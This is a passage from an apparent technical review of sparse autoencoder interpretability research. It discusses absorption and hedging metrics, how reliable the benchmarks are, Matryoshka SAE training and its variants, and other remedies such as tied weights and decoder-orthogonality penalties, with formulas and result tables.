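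where "abs" is the set of absorbing latents and "main" the set of main latents. This is the share of the first-letter direction that comes from the wrong latents. The score applies only if the main latents together add less of the probe direction than the activation contains, and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

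"Short" scores 1 because its main latent contributes nothing. In the toy example of partial absorption, the child's latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent's own latent supplied 0.22, so the score is 0.78.

| | Original rate | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of absorption | Ablating the latent changes the answer | The latent adds some of the probe direction |
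| Main latents | Must be silent | May fire weakly |
| Absorbing latents | One dominant latent | Any number |
| Result for one token | Yes or no | A fraction from 0 to 1 |
| Layers of Gemma-2-2B covered | 0 to 17 | All |

This more flexible metric no longer provides causal evidence. A latent can point slightly towards the probe by chance, without affecting how the model spells anything. The formula allows filters against this, including a minimum cosine with the probe and a limit on the number of absorbing latents, but the settings listed in the SAEBench paper switch them off. The minimum cosine is $-1$, the minimum share of the probe direction is 0, and the limit on absorbing latents is the size of the whole dictionary.

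A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a main latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe and fires alongside 60 unrelated latents, each a quarter as strong. In 2,304 dimensions, the unrelated latents will typically have cosines of about ±0.02 with the probe, half of them positive. The positive ones add about a fifth as much of the probe direction as the main latent does. The negative ones roughly cancel this, but the formula leaves them out. If the main latent supplies even slightly less than the full amount of the probe direction, the token scores about 0.17 even though no latent has absorbed anything.

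On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends as before. Absorption fell as L0 rose from 20 to 1,000 and increased with width, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The trends therefore don't depend on whether absorption is measured by ablation or projection, which makes them more credible than any single score. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse than every other design. (The paper's charts show one minus the absorption score, so higher is better.)

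### Scores in later layers and larger models

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) studies how deleting part of a language model's weights affects SAEs. As a baseline, the paper reports SAEBench results for intact models, with two averages for each model. The first is the fraction defined above. The second, full absorption, is closer to the original measure and covers cases where the main latents fail altogether and another latent takes over.

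| Model and layers | Absorption fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0–8 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 9–17 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 18–25 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all layers | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Mistral-7B, three layers | 0.429 | 0.415 |

The original method could not reach layers 18 to 25, where scores are about twice those of the middle layers. This supports the expectation that absorption continues there. It's less clear that absorption gets worse, because by then the model has already copied the letter elsewhere, and a probe at the word's own token may pick up information that the model no longer uses for this task.

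Absorption persists in the larger Gemma model. The much higher figures for Mistral-7B may have little to do with the model itself. Its SAEs come from a different developer and cover only three layers, and the choice of SAE alone can greatly change absorption.

The late-layer figures are also inconsistent with the published formula for the score. Under that formula, a token whose main latents are silent should score 1 if any other latent adds some of the probe direction, so the average fraction should be at least as high as the rate of full absorption. In the late layers it is lower (0.121 against 0.137). The benchmark's software probably applies stricter filters to the fraction than the paper lists. Stricter filters would reduce the chance alignments in the calculation above, but they would also mean that the published formula and settings are not a reliable guide to what a reported score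 measures.

### Hedging degree

Hedging needs a different test because the feature that leaks into a latent has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues added latents to an SAE and looked at what the original ones lost. If the "dog" latent contains a fifth of "labrador" only because "labrador" has no latent, then adding a "labrador" latent should remove that fifth from the "dog" latent.

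They trained an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens and made two copies. One received $N = 64$ new latents with random starting directions, and the other stayed as it was. Both copies then trained on the same further 250 million tokens, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference between them. For each original latent $i$, the change caused by the new latents is

$$\delta_i = d_i^{\,\text{extended}} - d_i^{\,\text{original}},$$

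the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies, all scaled to length one. The next step is to measure how much of this change lies within the space spanned by the new latents. For a set of directions $W$, the projection is

$$P_W\,\delta = W (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \delta.$$

Some overlap would occur by chance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of an arbitrary vector. Hedging degree subtracts the overlap with 64 random directions and averages over the original latents:

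$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big).$$

A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new latents' directions more than chance would predict.

Chanin and colleagues based hedging degree on the decoder because absorption doesn't change a parent latent's decoder direction, whereas that direction changes when the latent stops hedging. This reasoning is weaker when the new latent is the more general of the two. For example, if an SAE has a latent for "short" and gains one for "starts with S", the "short" latent already contains the "starts with S" direction and keeps it under absorption. Its decoder direction doesn't change, so hedging degree doesn't detect the remaining mixture.

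The experiments covered SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, and used Llama-3.2-1B as a check on a second model. Hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but never reached zero even in the widest. The layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs, which fits the toy-model result that a strong L1 penalty can prevent hedging between positively correlated features.

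Hedging degree falls as SAEs get wider, which agrees with the theory, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of width 128 by 50%, but one of width 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the wide SAE, most old latents may be unrelated to any of the 64 new features, which would pull the average towards zero. Those latents could still be hedging over thousands of other features that have no latents. Hedging degree therefore measures mixing only with the next 64 features the SAE would learn.

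Its value also depends on $N$. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, it kept rising until about 250 latents had been added. Chanin and colleagues chose $N = 64$, which is small compared with the number of dimensions in the space but large enough to average out the peculiarities of individual latents. Scores are comparable only if they use the same $N$.

The random baseline may be too low as well. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any changes to the old ones probably concentrate in those directions. They would then overlap more than random directions do, even without hedging. A small positive value, like those of the widest SAEs, is therefore weaker evidence of hedging than the large values at narrow widths.

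### A new latent for stylesheets

As a case study, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then trained the original and expanded SAEs for another 250 million tokens. The new latent came to fire on CSS files linked from web pages (CSS sets a page's fonts, colours and layout).

They then checked which old latent had lost the most along the new latent's direction. It was latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. Most of its strongest examples were links to stylesheets, but "rel" also appears in links to other files, such as icons. "Links to a stylesheet" is therefore nearly a child feature of "rel", and the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the stylesheet feature until that feature got its own latent.

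Hedging predicts this, and nobody chose the pair in advance. But it is one example, the latent with the largest loss out of 8,192, and the labels for both latents come from reading examples on which they fire. It illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't show how often old latents lose a child feature in this way.

### How far to trust the numbers

Absorption scores average over only 26 letters, which vary widely. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, report the spread for SAEs on layer 12 of a version of Gemma-2-2B with half of its weights removed. One SAE was trained on the intact model and the other on the pruned model:

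| SAE | Absorption fraction (standard deviation across letters) | Full absorption (standard deviation) | Main latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the intact model | 0.106 (0.103) | 0.102 (0.102) | 1.15 |
| Trained on the pruned model | 0.355 (0.229) | 0.001 (0.003) | 2.38 |

For the first SAE, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. If we treat the 26 letters as a sample of similar concepts, its score of 0.106 has a margin of error of about 0.04. Testing two SAEs on the same letters may not make the comparison much more precise, since different SAEs absorb different letters.

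The two SAEs also rank differently on the two scores. The second has more than three times the absorption fraction of the first but almost no full absorption, perhaps partly because it has about twice as many main latents per letter, so they are rarely all inactive at once. Other latents still supply, on average, a little over a third of its first-letter direction. Full absorption matters more for using the SAE to detect words that start with S, while the fraction matters more for studying which latents carry the information. Chanin and colleagues likewise decline to call either version of the metric superior in all cases.

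A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE, either. In the 2026 pruning study, Gupte and colleagues deleted the half of Gemma-2-9B's weights that were closest to zero and left the SAEs unchanged. The SAEs' mean squared error rose from 7.7 to 12.4, but the absorption fraction fell from 0.100 to 0.092 and full absorption from 0.065 to 0.062. The score averages only over tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so damage that makes some first letters undetectable may remove the difficult tokens from the test.

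Random seeds are another source of error. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, Chanin ran SAEBench's quality measures five times on the same SAE, changing only the seed. Single-latent probing accuracy averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Two SAEs tested once each would therefore have to differ by about 0.035 for the gap to be reliable at the 95% level. For a few other measures, the standard deviation was more than a fifth of the score.

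Retraining the SAEs caused more serious problems. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On single-latent probing with SAEBench's standard datasets, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

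Two of the measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed outright. Both test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. With 500 latents deleted, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained, and SAEs that matched the true features of synthetic data more closely scored lower on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either measure.

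The audit left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one particular fault instead of overall quality, so the audit doesn't establish how noisy it is. The score may be noisy, since it also depends on sparse probing to choose the main latents and draws on a narrow set of tasks, while the most reliable measure in the audit used 113 datasets. But Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in absorption between SAE designs, with gaps of 30–40% between Matryoshka SAEs and the rest. Gaps that large are less likely to result from the choice of random seed than the small differences between variants of one design. Synthetic data with known hierarchies, such as SynthSAEBench, would allow a direct check.

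Hedging degree has had less scrutiny, and Chanin and colleagues tested it only on language models of up to about 2 billion parameters. Each measurement requires training two SAEs further, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ can be computed from a finished dictionary. Unlike the absorption scores, however, hedging degree needs no labels and covers every latent in the SAE.

The reliance on spelling is harder to fix with more seeds or better filters. SAEBench warns that its absorption test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters, and Gupte and colleagues excluded Pythia-70M because it represents too few first letters to measure. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma, which they attribute to the smaller model's weaker grasp of concepts such as spelling. A low absorption score on a small model may therefore mean only that the model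 had few spelling features that could be absorbed.

Even on a capable model, the scores are computed over a vocabulary list in which each token counts once, however rare it is. SAEs are more likely to have separate latents for common words, and those are the latents that can absorb a first letter, so absorption may affect a larger share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary list.

First letters are also unusually clean parent features, because the hierarchy is strict and each child can be a single token, which an SAE easily learns to recognize. Karvonen and colleagues expect the same distortion wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" or "India" implies "Asia", but their test covers only letters. Zhang and colleagues tested concepts from WordNet, but they measured the reverse effect, in which the parent absorbs its children. A score of 0.1 for first letters is therefore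 good evidence that absorption happens in real SAEs, but it gives little idea of how often a latent for "mammal" would fail to activate on "pig".

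## Matryoshka training and the trade between absorption and hedging

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several widths at once within a single dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design to keep general latents intact as dictionaries grow.

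### The nested loss

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order, and a list of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ divides them into nested prefixes. The first prefix contains latents 1 to $m_1$, the second contains latents 1 to $m_2$, and the last contains the whole dictionary. Each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i .$$

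Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. An L1 version also adds a penalty to the loss for each prefix. A BatchTopK version selects the active latents once, across the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses those it contains.

In a standard SAE, the "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on "short" without increasing reconstruction error, because the latent for "short" adds the missing direction. But a prefix that contains only the general latent can't reconstruct that direction unless the general latent fires.

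The family of SAEs from the earlier absorption proof shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one inner prefix, which contains only the parent's latent. When parent and child are both present, the prefix reconstructs $(1-\delta) f_1$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. Its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 is the child's direction, which the prefix misses in any case, and absorption adds the $\delta^2$. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty by $\lambda\delta$, once for the full SAE and once for the prefix. The net change in the expected loss is

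$$p_{11}\left(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta\right),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, the parent's latent loses 2% of its activation when the child is present, whereas in a standard SAE it would fall silent.

With BatchTopK or TopK, whether the Matryoshka loss favors a faithful SAE over an absorbed one can depend on the number of prefixes. The earlier token has three features of strength 1 ("short", "starts with S" and a quotation) and a budget of two latents. If there are five prefixes, with the "starts with S" latent in the first and the other two latents only in the last, a faithful SAE has an error of 2 in each of the first four prefixes and 1 in the full dictionary, for a total of 9. An absorbed SAE has an error of 3 in each of the first four and none in the full dictionary, for a total of 12. With only one prefix besides the full dictionary, both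 totals would be 3.

The loss does not protect against absorption if a parent and its child are in the same group, because every prefix then contains either both or neither. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the first group had 2,048 latents, so there were many opportunities for absorption within it.

### Toy data, children's stories and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first trained a standard and a Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data. The features formed a tree in a 20-dimensional space, and each could occur only when its parent did. The Matryoshka SAE used ten prefix lengths, sampled anew for each batch. In the standard SAE, a parent's latent stopped firing whenever one of its children was present, and the decoder directions of parents and children overlapped heavily. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent kept firing and each latent closely matched one feature. Slight overlap with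 other features remained, which is consistent with mild hedging.

They then looked for absorption in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same L0 had separate latents for both names and a general one that also fired on them. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it clearly shows the intended result.

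The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and trained on 500 million tokens, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

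Matryoshka training reduced absorption by about 90% and explained variance by two percentage points. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its predictions worsened about as much as with other designs at high L0, and slightly more at low L0. Training took about 50% longer.

Some of the other gains are harder to interpret. The Matryoshka SAEs did much better on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's later audit found these two measures unreliable. Their decoder directions also overlapped less. Bussmann and colleagues measured this by training small "meta-SAEs" to rebuild each decoder direction from a few shared parts. The meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka dictionary and 55% in a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size. Reduced absorption should lower this overlap, since an absorbing latent shares a direction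 with its parent.

On models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features, Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage. They recovered the board state about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly less well at high L0.

### Absorption that remains

The calculation with $\delta = \lambda$ predicts that the parent's latent will still fire, but slightly too weakly. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, report something similar in SAEs trained on three image encoders. They distinguish a hard form of absorption, in which the parent's latent is silent, from a soft form, in which it fires more weakly as the child's fires more strongly. Matryoshka training reduced the hard form but not the soft one. But Grandien and colleagues had no list of true features and inferred which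 latents were parents and children from how often they fired together, so poor pairings could also weaken the relation between activation strengths.

Other results conflict more directly with those on Gemma. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured absorption of first letters and of families of concepts on layer 7 of GPT-2. At widths of 24,576 and 49,152, Matryoshka SAEs had more absorption than BatchTopK SAEs in five of six comparisons, in one case 35% compared with 21%. This may be partly because GPT-2 is an early and fairly weak model, on which absorption tests are less reliable. The grouping may also matter, because a Matryoshka SAE protects a parent feature only against absorption by children in later groups. The size of the reduction on Gemma therefore may not carry over to other models and concepts.

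### Inner prefixes as narrow SAEs

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE. If it has no latent for "labrador", it should hedge by mixing some "labrador" into its "dog" latent, and the later prefixes contain the same mixed latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

The argument has good indirect support. Hedging degree was highest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and the first Matryoshka prefix on Gemma had 2,048. But those measurements were on ordinary L1 and BatchTopK SAEs. The latents in a Matryoshka SAE's first prefix are also part of the full dictionary, where "labrador" may have its own latent. If it does, the loss for the full dictionary penalizes any "labrador" component in the "dog" latent, so a Matryoshka SAE should hedge less than a separate SAE as narrow as its first prefix.

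Hedging also gives the parent latent's encoder a positive component along the child feature, while absorption gives it a negative one. If the two effects are equal in size, they cancel and the latent responds only to the parent feature.

To use this, Chanin and colleagues gave the loss of each prefix its own weight, $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S_m \right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

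where $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty for the latents in the prefix. They call this a balance Matryoshka SAE. Setting every weight to 1 gives the usual Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the last to 0 gives a standard SAE.

The test used four orthogonal features, a parent and three children. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each child was present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents, and its only inner prefix, weighted by $\beta$, contained just the parent's latent. Training started from the correct dictionary, so any error came from the loss pulling the SAE away from it.

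With $\beta = 0$, the parent's encoder had negative components along all three children, which is absorption. When the parent's latent learned only from the inner prefix, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, the components were positive. With $\beta = 0.25$, they were nearly zero, and the SAE came close to the correct solution.

### Why one weight cannot suit every child

A simplified calculation shows what the right weight depends on. Take a single child, an L1 penalty and one inner prefix containing only the parent's latent. If the penalty is weak and the child is much rarer than the parent, the loss is lowest when the parent's latent contains roughly these amounts of the child's direction:

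$$\text{decoder: } h = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{p_{11}}{p_{10}}, \qquad \text{encoder: } h - \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}.$$

As before, $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. The term $h$ comes from hedging. Training the inner prefix alone would give $p_{11}/p_{10}$ and training the full dictionary alone would give zero, so $h$ is a weighted compromise between the two. The term $\lambda/2\beta$ comes from absorption. It balances the lower sparsity penalty when the parent's latent fires more weakly against the resulting error in the inner prefix.

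Hedging therefore depends on how often the child occurs with the parent, but in this approximation the absorption term does not. Limiting hedging requires a low $\beta$ when the child is common, and limiting absorption requires a high $\beta$ when it is rare.

Chanin and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed the chances of the three children to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. No value of $\beta$ balanced all three, and the best compromise was about 0.17. The formula agrees well with what they found. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.02$ roughly reproduces the first experiment, since it gives a best $\beta$ of 0.27 for children with a chance of 0.15. With the same penalty, the formula gives these values for the second:

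| Chance of the child when the parent is present | $\beta$ at which the errors cancel in the encoder | Predicted encoder component at $\beta = 0.17$ | Error after training at $\beta = 0.17$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | −0.06 | Slight absorption |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.02 | None reported |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | +0.09 | Slight hedging |

The formula treats each child separately and assumes it is rare, so the last row is only a rough estimate. But the best weights differ by a factor of about nine, and the children of a concept in a language model probably vary in frequency much more than these three do.

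Balancing offsets the two errors without removing either. If the two components cancel in the encoder for some child, the parent's latent correctly fires with the same strength whether or not that child is present. But $h$ is positive for any $\beta$ above 0, so the decoder direction still contains some of the child. In the first toy experiment this amount is about 0.035, too small to matter much, but it grows with the child's frequency.

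The cancellation also works only for features that tend to occur together. With anti-correlated features, hedging already produces a negative component, and a sparsity penalty does not offset it.

The loss also doesn't show which weights are right. Chanin and colleagues could compare the latents with the true features in the toy model, but on a language model they had to choose the weights by benchmark scores.

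### Choosing the weights on Gemma

For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40 and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. To avoid tuning five weights, they set the weight for the largest prefix to 1 and multiplied by a constant factor for each smaller prefix. For example, a multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from smallest prefix to largest. A multiplier of 1 gives a normal Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives a standard SAE. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier.

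A multiplier of around 0.75 did better than either extreme on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and still did well on absorption. Spurious correlation removal scores, however, were better at higher multipliers. This puzzled Chanin and colleagues because the metric is supposed to measure the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's audit makes the disagreement less surprising. Without these two measures, the case for 0.75 rests mainly on sparse probing and feature splitting. The ten seeds make this evidence stronger than a comparison of single SAEs, but it all comes from one layer of one model.

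Bussmann and colleagues had already tried something similar, weighting each prefix by the number of latents it added, which gave less weight to the inner prefixes. This improved Gemma's predictions from the reconstructions but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal, so they kept equal weights. The two papers' results are compatible, since both found that heavier inner prefixes helped with spurious correlation removal, but Chanin and colleagues gave more importance to sparse probing, which hedging should also affect.

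Changing the number of prefixes has a comparable effect. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three prefixes instead of five improved predictions but increased absorption. Using ten instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made predictions and the interpretability of the latents much worse. This fits the earlier calculation, in which each additional prefix between a parent and its child increases the loss from absorption.

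They also tried preventing the losses of later prefixes, which create the pressure towards absorption, from influencing earlier latents. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing and predictions got worse. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which accompanied a release of SAEs for three Gemma models, suggests that they got worse because some pressure towards absorption counteracts hedging in the inner prefixes.

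That release also included SAEs whose reconstruction loss changed from squared error to plain distance midway through training. Because squared error rewards hedging, this change could have reduced it, but the post reports little practical difference on language models.

### Later variants

Chanin and colleagues suggested learning a separate balance coefficient for each latent, which would account for children with different frequencies. They left this to future work, and later variants mostly change other parts of the design.

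The Ordered SAE, introduced in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), has no group sizes to choose because every latent ends its own prefix. The user still has to decide how much weight each prefix length receives. The main aim was to make SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same latents in the same order. On synthetic data with 100 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.81, against 0.50 for a Matryoshka SAE with five fixed groups. On Gemma-2-2B, the order and the earliest latents were more consistent between seeds than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the latents were less consistent when averaged over the whole dictionary.

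Wang and colleagues did not report absorption or hedging. The design should prevent any child later in the order from absorbing its parent, even a child that a Matryoshka SAE would have placed in the parent's group. But the design's shortest prefix has only one latent, the setting where hedging is easiest to produce.

Their paper contains a theorem that, under certain conditions, the loss is lowest at exactly the true dictionary, with features in order of frequency. This seems to rule out hedging, but it conflicts with the earlier calculations. If the first latent turns by a small angle $\theta$ towards a feature that sometimes occurs with its own, the error of the first prefix falls in proportion to $\theta$, while the error of the full dictionary rises only in proportion to $\theta^2$, so the total loss falls. The proof relies on a lemma that any minimum of the combined loss also minimizes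 the loss of the full dictionary, and this doesn't seem to hold when features occur together.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the groups but tried to find a small core of latents worth reusing. Starting from a public Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. Score each latent in the smallest prefix by its activation multiplied by the gradient of Gemma's prediction loss along its decoder direction. This estimates how much the latent matters to Gemma's next-token predictions.
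2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. Train a new SAE in which these latents belong to every prefix. Their encoder directions stay frozen, and everything else starts from scratch.

After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around this core at several values of L0. These SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether latents separate the different attributes of an entity. But at the lowest L0 values, automatic explanations of the latents became much less accurate. When they instead trained an SAE with 197 random core directions, it almost stopped using them, which suggests that the selection had found useful directions.

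Freezing an encoder direction prevents training from adding the negative component that causes absorption. In the main version, the core latents were also exempt from the limit on L0, so silencing one would not have freed a place for another latent. This exemption can't explain the whole improvement, because a version without it showed similar trends. But a frozen direction also keeps any hedging it had when selected, and the decoder can still hedge. Martin-Linares and Ling did not test for hedging, so the lower absorption may again have come with more hedging.

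*SAE++* (2026) proposes replacing the shared latents with a series of separate dictionaries, because every later prefix reuses an early latent even if its direction is wrong. The paper proves in a simplified linear model that such an error counts at several levels. Hedging in the first group is a plausible source of these errors. However, the theorem sums errors over all levels, and someone who uses only the full dictionary encounters the faulty latent only once.

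Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents overall on their synthetic benchmark, but latent quality dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents had died. So they gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

Despite the open questions about hedging, Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training in a major public release, Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. The aim was to fix flaws found in the first Gemma Scope, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* names absorption as the problem Matryoshka training was meant to reduce. The SAEs combine the nested loss with JumpReLU and, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*, an extra penalty on latents that fire very often. This penalty may partly conflict with the nested loss, which encourages the first latents to represent general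 concepts, because latents for the most general concepts, such as parts of speech, have to fire often.

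## Other objectives and encoders proposed as remedies

Matryoshka training changes which groups of latents must reconstruct the input. Other remedies change the latents' directions or how an SAE determines which latents fire. Most of them target absorption, and their developers have rarely tested them for hedging.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ. The simplest remedy is to make the two directions the same for each latent, so that $W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top$.

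In the four-feature toy model, an L1 SAE with tied weights recovers every feature, including the parent and child that an ordinary SAE distorts. It also recovers ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, though its reconstruction is no longer perfect. An untied encoder can rotate its directions away from overlapping features to cancel their interference, which a tied encoder can't do.

To see why tying helps, start with the correct directions $f_1$ for the parent and $f_2$ for the child. Then turn both latents by a small angle $\theta$ in the directions that absorption requires:

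$$l_1 = \cos\theta\, f_1 - \sin\theta\, f_2, \qquad l_2 = \sin\theta\, f_1 + \cos\theta\, f_2.$$

The latents are still at right angles and reconstruct every input exactly. But the child's latent now fires at $\sin\theta$ when the parent appears alone, which raises the summed activation from 1 to about $1 + \theta$. When both features are present, the sum falls only from 2 to about $2 - \theta^2$. For small angles the L1 penalty therefore rises, which pushes the latents back towards the correct directions.

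Tied weights don't always prevent absorption in TopK SAEs. Suppose $k = 1$, and the two latents point along $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When both features are present, the latents' values are 1 and 1.41, so TopK keeps the second and reconstructs the input exactly. When the parent $f_1$ is present alone, the values are 1 and 0.71, so TopK keeps the first, which also reconstructs the input exactly. This is full absorption with no reconstruction error. At $k = 2$ the same dictionary reconstructs the parent alone poorly, because both latents fire and together add too much. The toy tests of tied weights covered only L1 SAEs.

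### Penalizing similar decoder directions

Absorption makes the decoder directions of a parent and child more similar. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a term to the usual loss that penalizes the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and that of its most similar neighbour.

An SAE with 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs to compare. OrtSAE therefore shuffles the latents into blocks of 8,192, searches for neighbours only within each block, and computes the penalty on every fifth training step. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OrtSAE had less than half as much absorption as a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

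This effect is larger than the earlier "short" example would suggest. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for that feature, so a penalty on similar directions should barely affect it. It isn't clear why the penalty works so well. The penalty may also do harm where the language model represents two concepts in similar directions, because it pushes apart latents that ought to be similar.

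Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used a penalty on all pairs of decoder directions,

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2,$$

which they estimated from 1,024 random latents at each step. Their aim was to change one concept inside a model without disturbing others. After training the SAE, they also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B with the SAE inserted halfway through its layers. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems did not fall significantly as the penalty increased, and swapping the latents for people's names had fewer side effects. But the language model had adapted to the dictionary, so the experiment doesn't tell us whether the original model's features were nearly orthogonal.

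### Cross-sample consistency

Jin and colleagues instead attribute absorption to inconsistent use of latents across samples. An ordinary SAE chooses the best latents for each input separately, so nothing forces it to represent the same concept with the same latent every time.

Their method, C²R, therefore adds a term that looks at a whole batch. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations across the batch, $j(i)$ its most similar neighbour, and $\rho_i$ the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, or zero if this is negative. With $n$ latents, the term is

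$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert\big).$$

The norms make the penalty larger when the SAE divides one concept between two latents. If one latent fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs, its norm is 10. If two latents each fire on 50 of these inputs, their norms add up to 14.1. The factor $\rho_i^2$ restricts the penalty to latents with similar directions, since the SAE would otherwise merge unrelated concepts.

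Absorption is a harder case than this even split, because the child's latent has to fire anyway. The toy model's frequencies show what each part of the penalty does. Out of 100 inputs, 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both features, and $\delta$ is again the degree of absorption:

| $\delta$ | Summed activation (L1) | Sum of the two norms | $\rho^2$ | $\rho^2$ times the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
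| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.82 |

The sum of the norms is lowest at $\delta = 1/3$, so the norms alone would favour partial absorption. Jin and colleagues' proof has a condition that reflects this. The norms penalize further absorption only once $\delta$ is above

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}},$$

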